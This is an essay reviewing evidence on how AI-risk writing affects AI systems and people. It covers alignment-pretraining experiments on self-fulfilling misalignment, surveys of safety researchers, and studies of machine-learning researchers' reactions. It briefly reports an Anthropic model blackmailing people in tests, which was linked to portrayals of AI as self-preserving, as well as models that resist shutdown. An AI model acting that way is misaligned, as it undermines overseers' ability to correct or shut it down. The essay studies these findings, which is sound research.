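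Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that much of the disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. If it is hard but Anthropic's methods can solve it, a well-run company that cares may be enough. If it is far beyond those methods, the outlook is bad for everyone. Whether a researcher should quit also depends on how many others do. One who quits may be replaced by somebody less worried, while a few hundred leaving together might slow a company down. Bengio's appeal is stronger as a call for many researchers to leave together, but each reader has to decide individually.

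### Stories in the training data

The warnings might also affect AI systems directly. Language models learn from internet text, including novels about murderous robots and papers about models that deceive their developers. If most of the AIs in that text behave badly, a model that is told it is an AI might behave badly too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported the first controlled test. It compared four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that differed only in what their pretraining text said about AI. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the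 ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. Some scenarios matched the invented documents. Others came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

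| What the model read about AI | Matching scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What a model read about AI clearly affected its behaviour here, but extra bad stories had much less effect than good ones. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the others. All four models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Strangely, the model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary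 one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that appeared often in the earlier training text. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. They also report in their forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* that later training on harmless material reduced the benefit of post-training.

These were multiple-choice questions put to models far smaller than commercial ones. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The researchers gave one copy 230,000 of the good documents, another 230,000 of the bad ones and a third neither, then trained all three to reason but gave them no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies scored in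 the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the earlier models. In more realistic conversations, good and bad documents mostly led to similar behaviour, and on one test the copy with the bad documents did better. When the models worked as agents, there was no significant difference on average. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found similar fragility in other models, where a small amount of conflicting later training could override the documents' effect.

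Anthropic nevertheless thinks the effect explains its blackmail results. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying it believes the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic says that later models, whose training included examples of ethical reasoning and positive portrayals of AI, never blackmailed anyone in its tests. This is good evidence that the training works, but weaker evidence that internet text caused the blackmail, because the training could have stopped the behavior whatever its cause. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in attributing its model's misconduct to other people's writing.

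None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI-risk books. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed nearly everything about AI, so it's unclear how much of the 14-point improvement came from removing warnings. The amount of text was also huge. The bad stories totaled about 5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), which equals 50,000 popular books if each has roughly 100,000 tokens.

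Alex Turner, whose 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* helped inspire the experiment, later added a disclaimer that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions. He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of other tokens, and wanted developers to change how they train AI. Authors who still want to help could write stories like the good ones in the experiment, many of which show an AI considering the misaligned action and deciding against it. Those stories worked much better than removing the subject altogether.

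## Whether the writing brings people into safety research

AI-risk writing helped inspire some people to build powerful AI, but its defenders say it also brought many into safety research. The best evidence comes from two surveys, in 2020 and 2023, in which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of that research, asked people what had led them into their work. Respondents gave writing a fair share of the credit both times, though they credited organizations more in 2020 and student groups and career advice more in 2023.

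### Two surveys

Open Philanthropy invited people to the 2020 survey mainly because its staff or advisers knew them and expected their careers to do an unusual amount of good. Most of the 217 respondents worked on or were interested in problems affecting the long-term future, so not all of them focused on AI. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reports how they divided credit among 34 organizations, bodies of writing and meeting places linked to effective altruism. Depending on the measure, organizations got 60–70% of the reported influence, writing and other content 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer were all in the top group, alongside 80,000 Hours and a few other organizations, so some individuals' writing apparently mattered to respondents as much as whole organizations did.

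In 2023 the funder asked 329 people to list their top four influences without suggesting any. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published the counts. She helps run Coefficient Giving's grants for field-building. These are the most common answers, along with the writers named by at least 4% of respondents:

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
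| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

Respondents named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord 61 times in total, but each respondent could name more than one of them. The number of people who named at least one is between 37 (11%), if everyone who named Bostrom or Ord also named Yudkowsky, and 61 (19%), if nobody named more than one.

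Some of that credit belongs to writing that isn't about AI risk. Yudkowsky also wrote long essays on how to reason well and a novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read the novel at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. It is unknown how many of the 37 respondents who credited Yudkowsky had his warnings about AI in mind. Bostrom and Ord alone account for 12 to 24 people, or 4–7% of respondents.

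### Why there is no single figure

The 20–30% from 2020 is a share of influence, while the 11–19% from 2023 is a share of people, so they don't estimate the same thing. Even the 2020 survey supports several figures. Besides rating the 34 items, respondents listed the factors in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. When Rose counted conversations with particular people as a separate category, writing's share fell to about 15% of the answers that fitted a category. Only 38% of all answers did, and the rest included things like a supportive family or a naturally open mind. Writing therefore made up roughly 6% of everything people listed.

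The rankings also depended on whether the questionnaire listed possible influences. Open Philanthropy came first or second when its name was listed, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of influences themselves. Open Philanthropy could see who gave each answer, so people who might later want a grant had a reason to answer favorably. Local and student groups, by contrast, rose from fourth or seventh place with prompting to first or joint first without it.

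The 2023 survey avoided the prompting, but a funder was still asking about its own grantees. Bergal's team found some respondents through the organizations it was trying to assess, and she warns that knowing who was asking may have influenced their answers. 60% of respondents named a programme or organization that her team was funding. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours, itself one of the grantees, cites a Coefficient Giving survey with a similar result to argue that the field would not have grown nearly as much without active field-building.

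This way of finding respondents probably makes books look less important than they were. Someone who read *Superintelligence* alone, took a machine-learning job and later moved into safety work was less likely to be on the funder's list than someone who had been through a student group. Finding respondents another way can produce very different results. In early 2021 the organization AI Safety Support circulated a survey as widely as it could. One of the people behind it, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Those respondents would presumably have ranked his videos near the top of a list of influences.

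Many people who now publish on safety may never have been on any such list. By one count, which used a language model to classify conference papers, there were 9 AI safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Five of the 9 had a known safety organization or funder behind them, compared with 150 of the 954. The surveys provide little evidence about why the people who wrote the other 804 took up the subject.

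The survey data are also old. Rose thinks most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018, the years just after *Superintelligence*. Bergal says the 2023 survey mainly captured 2020 to 2022, and warns against treating it as up to date. Bostrom dropped from the top group to 12 mentions, which might mean that his book had lost influence by then, but the change in the question could also explain the drop. Both surveys predate *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they can't measure its influence.

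### The people who are missing

Rose acknowledged that the 2020 data are mostly about success stories, which is a bigger limitation. This survivorship bias can distort the findings in worse ways than exaggerating a book's benefits.

Suppose 50 students would have gone into safety research in some year without a certain book. The book attracts another 30 but puts off 20 of the original 50. Sixty people enter, half of them credit the book, and the field has gained ten researchers. Now suppose the book puts off 35 of the 50 instead. Only 45 people enter, so the field has lost five researchers, yet two-thirds of the entrants credit the book. A survey of the entrants would make the book look better in the second case, even though it did harm.

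These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the 2020 survey, some people who stayed did report mixed feelings. Respondents reported dislike or harm more often for items associated with the rationalist movement, which grew up around LessWrong, than for other items, although some of the rationalist items still had a large positive effect overall. Bergal accepts that outreach can misrepresent ideas or alienate people who would have been sympathetic. Her best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm, but that is her judgment of the whole effort, not a finding of either survey.

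People can also give a book credit for a decision they would have made anyway. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a safety organization, knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it, but assumed no one would in his lifetime. A book saying it was frightening would have added little. At Harvard he joined a student reading group on AI safety and made most of his close friends there. He thinks he probably wouldn't have considered a career in the field without being around people who were planning one.

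### First a book, then a group

Unlike percentages, career histories can show the order of events. Marius Hobbhahn's began in 2015, when someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. A grant in 2022 let him do safety research on the side. The next year he paused the doctorate to join MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

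When Bergal asked Hobbhahn what had mattered most, he talked about people he looked up to, the grants and MATS, without which he said Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist", but he didn't mention *Superintelligence*. If he had answered the 2023 survey the same way, the book would have got no credit, even though by his own account his career started with it. He might well have come across the subject some other way, since he studied machine learning when the book was famous. But his case shows that a count of top influences can easily miss an early one.

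Gabriel Wu's story is similar. When he arrived at Harvard, someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, so he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk. He went on to a workshop, a research bootcamp and an internship, became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He gives much of the credit to the students who kept pushing him to apply for things. But Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, ranks *The Precipice* second among his influences, after his university's effective altruism group, because the book convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it now.

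Reading alone didn't bring Nanda into AI safety. Years after finding LessWrong, he still thought of the field as "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people working in the field. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided to try a year of safety internships instead.

Bergal picked these histories herself, and says they are to some extent cherry-picked. Books play a larger part in other accounts. When eleven safety researchers described their paths in separate interviews, three named *Superintelligence* as especially important in their decision to work on safety, and three named 80,000 Hours' writing. This was not a random sample either, since all eleven knew the effective altruism or rationalist communities. One was Alex Turner, who later proved the result about shutdown and reward functions. He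 read *Superintelligence* in 2017 while working on a doctorate in AI that had nothing to do with safety. It convinced him that safety was a big problem, and he changed his research topic and his supervisor. His is an especially clear case of a book redirecting a researcher, because he was already working in AI on something else.

Another of the eleven, Stephen Casper, was in his university's effective altruism club when *Superintelligence* turned him from biology toward machine learning. He later taught practical machine learning to a student, Max Nadeau, who had worried about AI since high school but didn't know anyone was working on the problem. Nadeau now helps award Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research. He credits a workshop and the safety community at Harvard, so a survey would record those but not the book that changed his teacher's plans.

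In most of these histories, a book or some earlier reading made the problem seem real, and other people made working on it seem possible. Bergal suspects that people who have been following the subject online in a detached way start to take a career change seriously when they meet others at the same stage. If so, it is partly a mistake to ask whether books or groups deserve the credit, since groups need people who already care and reading groups need something to read. Publishers of the arguments have begun to plan for this. On the day the 2025 book came out, MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions, along with possible free copies and help finding facilitators. In *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, the Center for AI Safety invites the book's readers to join a newsletter and recommends its own textbook.

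Bergal notes that a few works reach enormous numbers of people and most reach hardly anyone, while an event can change careers without being exceptionally good. A funder could therefore reasonably prefer to pay for ten workshops rather than ten books, even if the best book had done more than any workshop.

### More applicants than places

The field has certainly grown. *Building the field of AI safety* puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has a more detailed estimate for the last three of those years, in full-time equivalents:

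| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 300 | 600 | 2 times |
| Other safety work | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 times |

Books alone don't explain when the field grew. In 2017, three years after *Superintelligence* came out, the field was still tiny. The 2025 book came out that September, too late to explain much of the later growth. Between 2022 and 2025, language models became famous and funders paid for many more training programmes. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to the models' fame and a good deal to field-building. Burden and colleagues' account of a joint rallying cry suggests that books may have prepared people to respond when the models arrived, but growth figures can't separate that effect from the others.

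More people now want to enter safety research than there is room for. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 round. It has space for about 120 fellows in each round, or roughly one place for every 18 applicants. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* says that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. A book that persuaded another thousand people to apply would let MATS choose more carefully, but it would add few researchers unless somebody also paid for more places and found more mentors.

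A new book might help more by attracting people with rarer skills. Research fellowships across the field were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while fellowships for other roles, such as running organizations, were expected to train about 300. Bergal thinks many of the people safety organizations now hire for technical or policy work would do more good by building up the field.

People disagree about whether new researchers are still worth recruiting. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research. Someone replied that people in the field do most of their good by helping others understand AI and its dangers, not through research. As for whether there is still time for recruiting to pay off, one participant said they had often seen newcomers do useful work in less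 than a year. Another commenter objected to the pressure on people with a decade's experience in public health or feeding the homeless to switch to AI. Recruiting such people is worthwhile only if safety research gains more than their previous work loses.

### The 2025 book so far

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and millions of people watched interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares. MIRI (2025) reported both figures in December but thought it too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. The figures measure attention and give little indication of how many readers became researchers.

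MIRI focused on technical work until about 2022. It now does only a small amount of technical alignment research and spends most of its effort warning the public and designing ways to halt AI development. When it announced new jobs "in the wake of the success" of the book, it wanted to hire between two and eight people for its communications team. It was not mainly looking for researchers, so any recruits to technical safety work would be a side effect.

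The clearest change since publication is in donations to MIRI, which held its first fundraiser in six years that December. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people, 195 of them new donors, gave $1.8 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. The book may have prompted some of these donations, but because MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, the new donors would also include people who had become worried about AI since then for other reasons.

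One small study measured how the book's argument affected an audience. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a questionnaire both before and after. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

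So hearing the argument for an hour can change newcomers' minds, at least for that evening. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, though, and there was no comparison group. The questionnaire covered beliefs but not career plans, and the audience was an unlikely source of recruits anyway, since it had as many retired people as students and postdocs (13 of each).

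## How machine-learning researchers react to the arguments

ML researchers do much of the work that will make AI safer or more dangerous. Buck thought Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes sound like blowhards to them, but that was one person's impression. Three studies have recorded researchers' own reactions to arguments about AI risk. In two of them, from 2022, researchers rated introductory texts or discussed the arguments in long interviews. The third, published in 2025, was an experiment that randomly assigned them different readings. All three were small, and none tested a whole popular book. The closest text they tested was a short 2014 essay by Stuart Russell.

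### Which introductions researchers liked

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns sent eight introductions to AI safety to randomly chosen authors of papers at leading ML conferences. About 28 people read or watched all eight and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. Gates and Burns published a rough order for each question, shown here with ties sharing a rank:

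| Introduction | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, opening posts of *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on how researchers see AI's future | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay urging language researchers to engage with safety | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman, post on common arguments about alignment | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3= | 2= | 4= |
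| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 6= | not given | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on AI that seeks power | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Researchers tended to prefer technical pieces that other ML researchers had written for them. They agreed least with Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces, although both are favourites in the effective altruism movement. Cotra's essay ranked higher for informativeness, tying with Russell's, so readers could apparently learn from a piece without agreeing with it. In their comments, researchers repeatedly asked to hear from people who work on AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. Reviewers later made much the same complaints about the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

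Steinhardt's first place is a little surprising given those comments, because his series defends the philosophy approach to colleagues who trust only data. Perhaps researchers listened to him because he works in ML himself and based his argument on the field's history.

When Gates and Burns posted their results on two forums, some readers doubted that the ratings measured persuasion. Gates and Burns had not asked how much each piece changed anyone's mind. The Steinhardt posts that researchers read make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. One commenter guessed that a typical ML researcher would read them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field with arguments behind it. Another pointed out that an article on a different subject could have received the highest ratings.

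This objection is strong, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking. Gates spent the entire talk on alignment and existential risk and still came second. However, the raters knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, though Gates thought they had been quite willing to criticize.

Another reader suspected that the researchers were responding to status, finding a claim insightful when it came from someone they respected and speculative when it came from a stranger. The reader suggested testing this by showing people the same texts with the names switched. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted that there would be money or time for the test. If status matters a great deal, the same argument might fail in a book by Yudkowsky but succeed in one by Bengio.

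The readers also argued about tactics. One suggested starting with points that researchers already accept and letting them work out the implications. Another worried that this method could persuade people of a false conclusion just as well, because it doesn't depend on whether the argument is true. The first replied that sceptics were welcome to use the same approach, and that people whose attention is drawn to a topic can still reject the conclusion.

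### After an hour's conversation

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers the year before to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited.

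Researchers were divided on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often expected normal development to solve the problem or testing to catch it. Some said people have alignment problems too. Those who rejected the second mostly thought designers would not build a system with such incentives, or that human or AI oversight would stop it from acting on them. Seventeen brought up misuse of AI as the greater worry. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment before, although 76% had heard of AI safety.

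*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) reports the results of a follow-up email sent to 86 of the researchers five or six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 51% (about 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. Oddly, none of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

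These figures are high for a single conversation, but both come from yes-or-no questions asked by the person who had done the interviews. A researcher who became more convinced that the arguments were wrong could truthfully report a lasting effect on their beliefs, and a "new action" might be anything from reading a paper to starting a project. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have changed their views or their work anyway. The 95% reply rate does suggest that few of them resented the experience.

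When asked at the time whether they had changed their minds about anything, 24 of the 58 researchers who answered said yes, though Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). Little else predicted who would be affected. Researchers who found the arguments valid at the outset were no more likely than others to report a lasting effect or a new action.

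Sympathy for the arguments was easier to predict. Researchers who rejected them had, on average, a lower h-index, a measure of how often others cite someone's papers, and those who accepted them tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these may be due to chance. Still, they count against the idea that only weaker researchers take the arguments seriously. Researchers rarely worried about human-level AI unless they believed it would arrive, and 22% thought it never would. That view is probably rarer now that AI systems prove major theorems.

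Of the 55 researchers who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or an incentive. Gates concluded that researchers want concrete problems close to their current work, which they can take on without abandoning it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered some in 2016, but popular books rarely do. Some of the uninterested researchers said they would want examples of the dangers in existing systems. Experimenters have since found models that resist shutdown, so an interviewer in 2026 could give far better examples than Gates could in 2022.

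An interviewer can also respond to each researcher's objections, which a book can't. Gates's results are therefore better evidence for talking to researchers individually than for writing to them all at once.

### Four readings and no clear effect

The experiment comes from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom were from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

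Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, read a passage that took less than five minutes, and then rated the statements again. The statements included "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". A computer assigned each person one of four passages:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
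- an excerpt from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes an AI race in the near future
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention existential risk and served as the comparison

After reading the passages, respondents were slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the passages about risk. Some comments were scathing. One respondent objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending a trend line into the future as if the trend had to continue.

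Field suggests that people held on to their views because those views form coherent, resistant worldviews. The experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. When a study compares the average answers of two groups, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is roughly:

smallest reliable difference = 2.8 × SD × √(2 ÷ *n*)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and *n* is the number of people in each group. The multiplier 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 22 people in each group, the formula gives 0.84 × SD. The standard deviations for Field's nine statements ranged from 1.03 to 1.32, so the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was between 0.87 and 1.11 points, or about one point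 on a five-point scale.

The study could reliably detect only shifts of one point or more, which is a lot to expect from a five-minute reading. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57, so a one-point shift would have moved the average academic more than halfway to the safety researchers' view. The study would probably have missed a half-point shift from Russell's excerpt, even though that would be a large effect for such a short text.

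Each respondent had also answered before reading, so Field could detect somewhat smaller differences by comparing how much people's answers changed. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, for example, the smallest detectable difference would fall to about 0.6 points. Detecting a quarter-point difference between final answers would take about 355 people in each group. At this survey's completion rate, Field would have had to email roughly 18,000 researchers.

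People who dislike the subject may also have ignored the email. Thomas Dietterich declined a larger survey and explained why to Scientific American, so the survey's results don't include his scepticism. With a response rate of 10%, many other sceptics could be missing too.

### Whether reading causes concern

Field found that respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried about it, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, books and essays might persuade many researchers simply by explaining the ideas.

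Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the fair point in *AI Risk Skepticism* that experts in computer vision or neural networks are not necessarily experts in safety, just as someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. He also writes that education seems to be the only way to reduce what he calls denial, and that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. But several of the critics discussed above, including Barnett and his colleagues, know the literature well and are still unconvinced.

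Field's abstract also understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. It puts the figure at only 21%, but in the results that is the share who knew the idea "well" or "fairly well". Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little about it. So at least 37% had heard of the idea, and probably quite a few more.

People can hold the belief without knowing the term. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are consistent, since someone can think that a danger is real but that people exaggerate it.

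The link between knowledge and concern was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some differences look larger as percentages. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

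A strong correlation between reading about AI risk and worrying about it wouldn't show that the reading caused the worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger and learn its vocabulary than people who think it absurd. Expecting powerful AI soon could also lead someone both to read more and to worry more.

The safety researchers in the sample also complicate the result. They know the terms from their job, and many people take that job because they are worried. If nearly all of them knew instrumental convergence well, and knowledge of it were unrelated to concern among everyone else, a rough calculation from Field's averages would still give an overall correlation of about −0.2. Ten or so safety researchers could therefore account for nearly all of the correlation.

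At the Harvard event, by contrast, people who had already heard more about AI risk gave lower estimates of the chance of a catastrophe after the talk, with a correlation of −0.25. Kestin and Soares had found no significant link before the talk, and one appeared afterwards because newcomers raised their estimates the most. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates, may have been better placed to weigh the counterarguments. Kestin had asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. This is speculation based on two people, and the experts may not have been ML researchers. But it fits the idea that an argument has most effect on people hearing it for the first time. Gates saw a possible hint of this in the interviews, where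 researchers new to the subject seemed somewhat more likely to report lasting effects, though by 2026 few ML researchers can be entirely new to it.

Spending more time with the arguments doesn't guarantee that people will change their minds either. In April and May 2023, forecasting researchers asked 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were worried about it to work through their disagreement together. Neither group moved substantially toward the other. Their estimates were about 20 percentage points apart, and the most promising question was expected to narrow that gap by only one point. The participants were forecasters and subject experts rather than a sample of ML researchers, but they spent far longer on the arguments than Field's readers did.

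### Backlash

Public writing about AI risk would do harm if it made researchers hostile. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it has made some of them hostile. In his account, the sober tone of *Superintelligence* and warnings from celebrities brought long-term AI a burst of serious attention, which then "sparked backlash" from people who wanted the focus to stay on existing systems.

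Baum gives three reasons researchers might react this way. First, they regard claims about distant AI as speculative and untestable, and so outside normal science. Second, they worry about their reputation. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote that his colleagues avoided work on very advanced AI because it would "risk losing our respectability". Third, they remember the field's cycles of hype and disappointment, when failed predictions of human-level machines led to "AI winters". Baum concludes that such researchers "can resent the mere mention of long-term AI".

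His earlier paper, *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017), offers a psychological explanation. Baum argues that getting researchers to want to build beneficial AI matters at least as much as imposing rules and incentives on them. Such measures can backfire if the people they target resent them, much as a ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn it in protest. A book that asks governments to shut down a field could plausibly provoke the same reaction. Baum recommends paying attention to what researchers care about, choosing messengers they respect and framing the message to appeal to them. Gates and Burns's ratings fit that advice fairly well.

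Baum's evidence for a backlash is his own reading, observation and contact with the two sides. He cites Ng's remark about Mars, Etzioni's article and an essay by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who called the warnings a distraction from discrimination by existing systems. These examples show that people objected in public, but not that the warnings made anyone less sympathetic, since Ng and Crawford might have held the same views if Bostrom had never published his book.

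Yampolskiy reports that after a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its writers because they feared for the future funding of AI research. He also collects insults that critics have directed at people who worry about AI, including "crypto-religious" and "fearmongers". But a collection of insults isn't evidence of how common the hostility is, and people who worry about AI can be hostile too. Yampolskiy calls the sceptics very smart and ethical, but he also compares scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial and mentions tobacco companies when he discusses researchers' conflicts of interest. A researcher who meets the argument in that form might well become less willing to listen.

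None of the three studies found a clear backlash. Concern rose slightly after the readings in Field's experiment, and nearly all of Gates's interviewees were willing to write back. However, researchers who had already become hostile because of the warnings could have declined to take part. Measuring a backlash would require recruiting researchers without telling them the subject, giving some a chapter of a popular book on AI risk and others something unrelated, and checking later whether the first group had become more dismissive of safety research.

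Baum advises emphasizing near-term AI in many cases, since researchers and officials are more interested in it, and looking for technical work that would make both present and future systems safer. This would probably annoy fewer people, but it might repeat the problem with Steinhardt's popular posts if researchers welcome the message because it leaves out the part they reject.

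## Whether extinction warnings crowd out other research and concerns

Baum advises people to emphasize near-term AI partly because researchers would rather hear about it. The distraction argument, that extinction warnings draw attention away from other concerns, gives another reason to do so. Lennard repeated it in September 2026, writing that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. This is a causal claim that evidence can support or undermine, but the best evidence so far comes from the general public, whose worries affect research less directly than the decisions of funders and researchers do.

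### What people worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments that tested the argument on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read headlines about harm AI already does to society, and others read headlines about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about catastrophic and immediate risks.

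Headlines warning of catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more than extinction did.

Unlike Field's experiment, Hoes and Gilardi's was large enough for a finding of no effect to be informative. By the same formula, comparing two groups of 900 people can reliably detect a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, and they had enough participants for twelve groups of that size. If reading about extinction made people noticeably less worried about bias or lost jobs, at least in the next few minutes, Hoes and Gilardi would probably have seen it.

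But someone filling in a questionnaire can be very worried about every risk. Money and working hours are limited, so a researcher with time for one grant proposal has to choose. A harder test would give people a fixed budget to divide among AI's risks and measure which ones received less after they read about extinction. It would also use researchers or grant officers, since none of the participants had been chosen for having any say over research. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than reading a book or following the subject for years.

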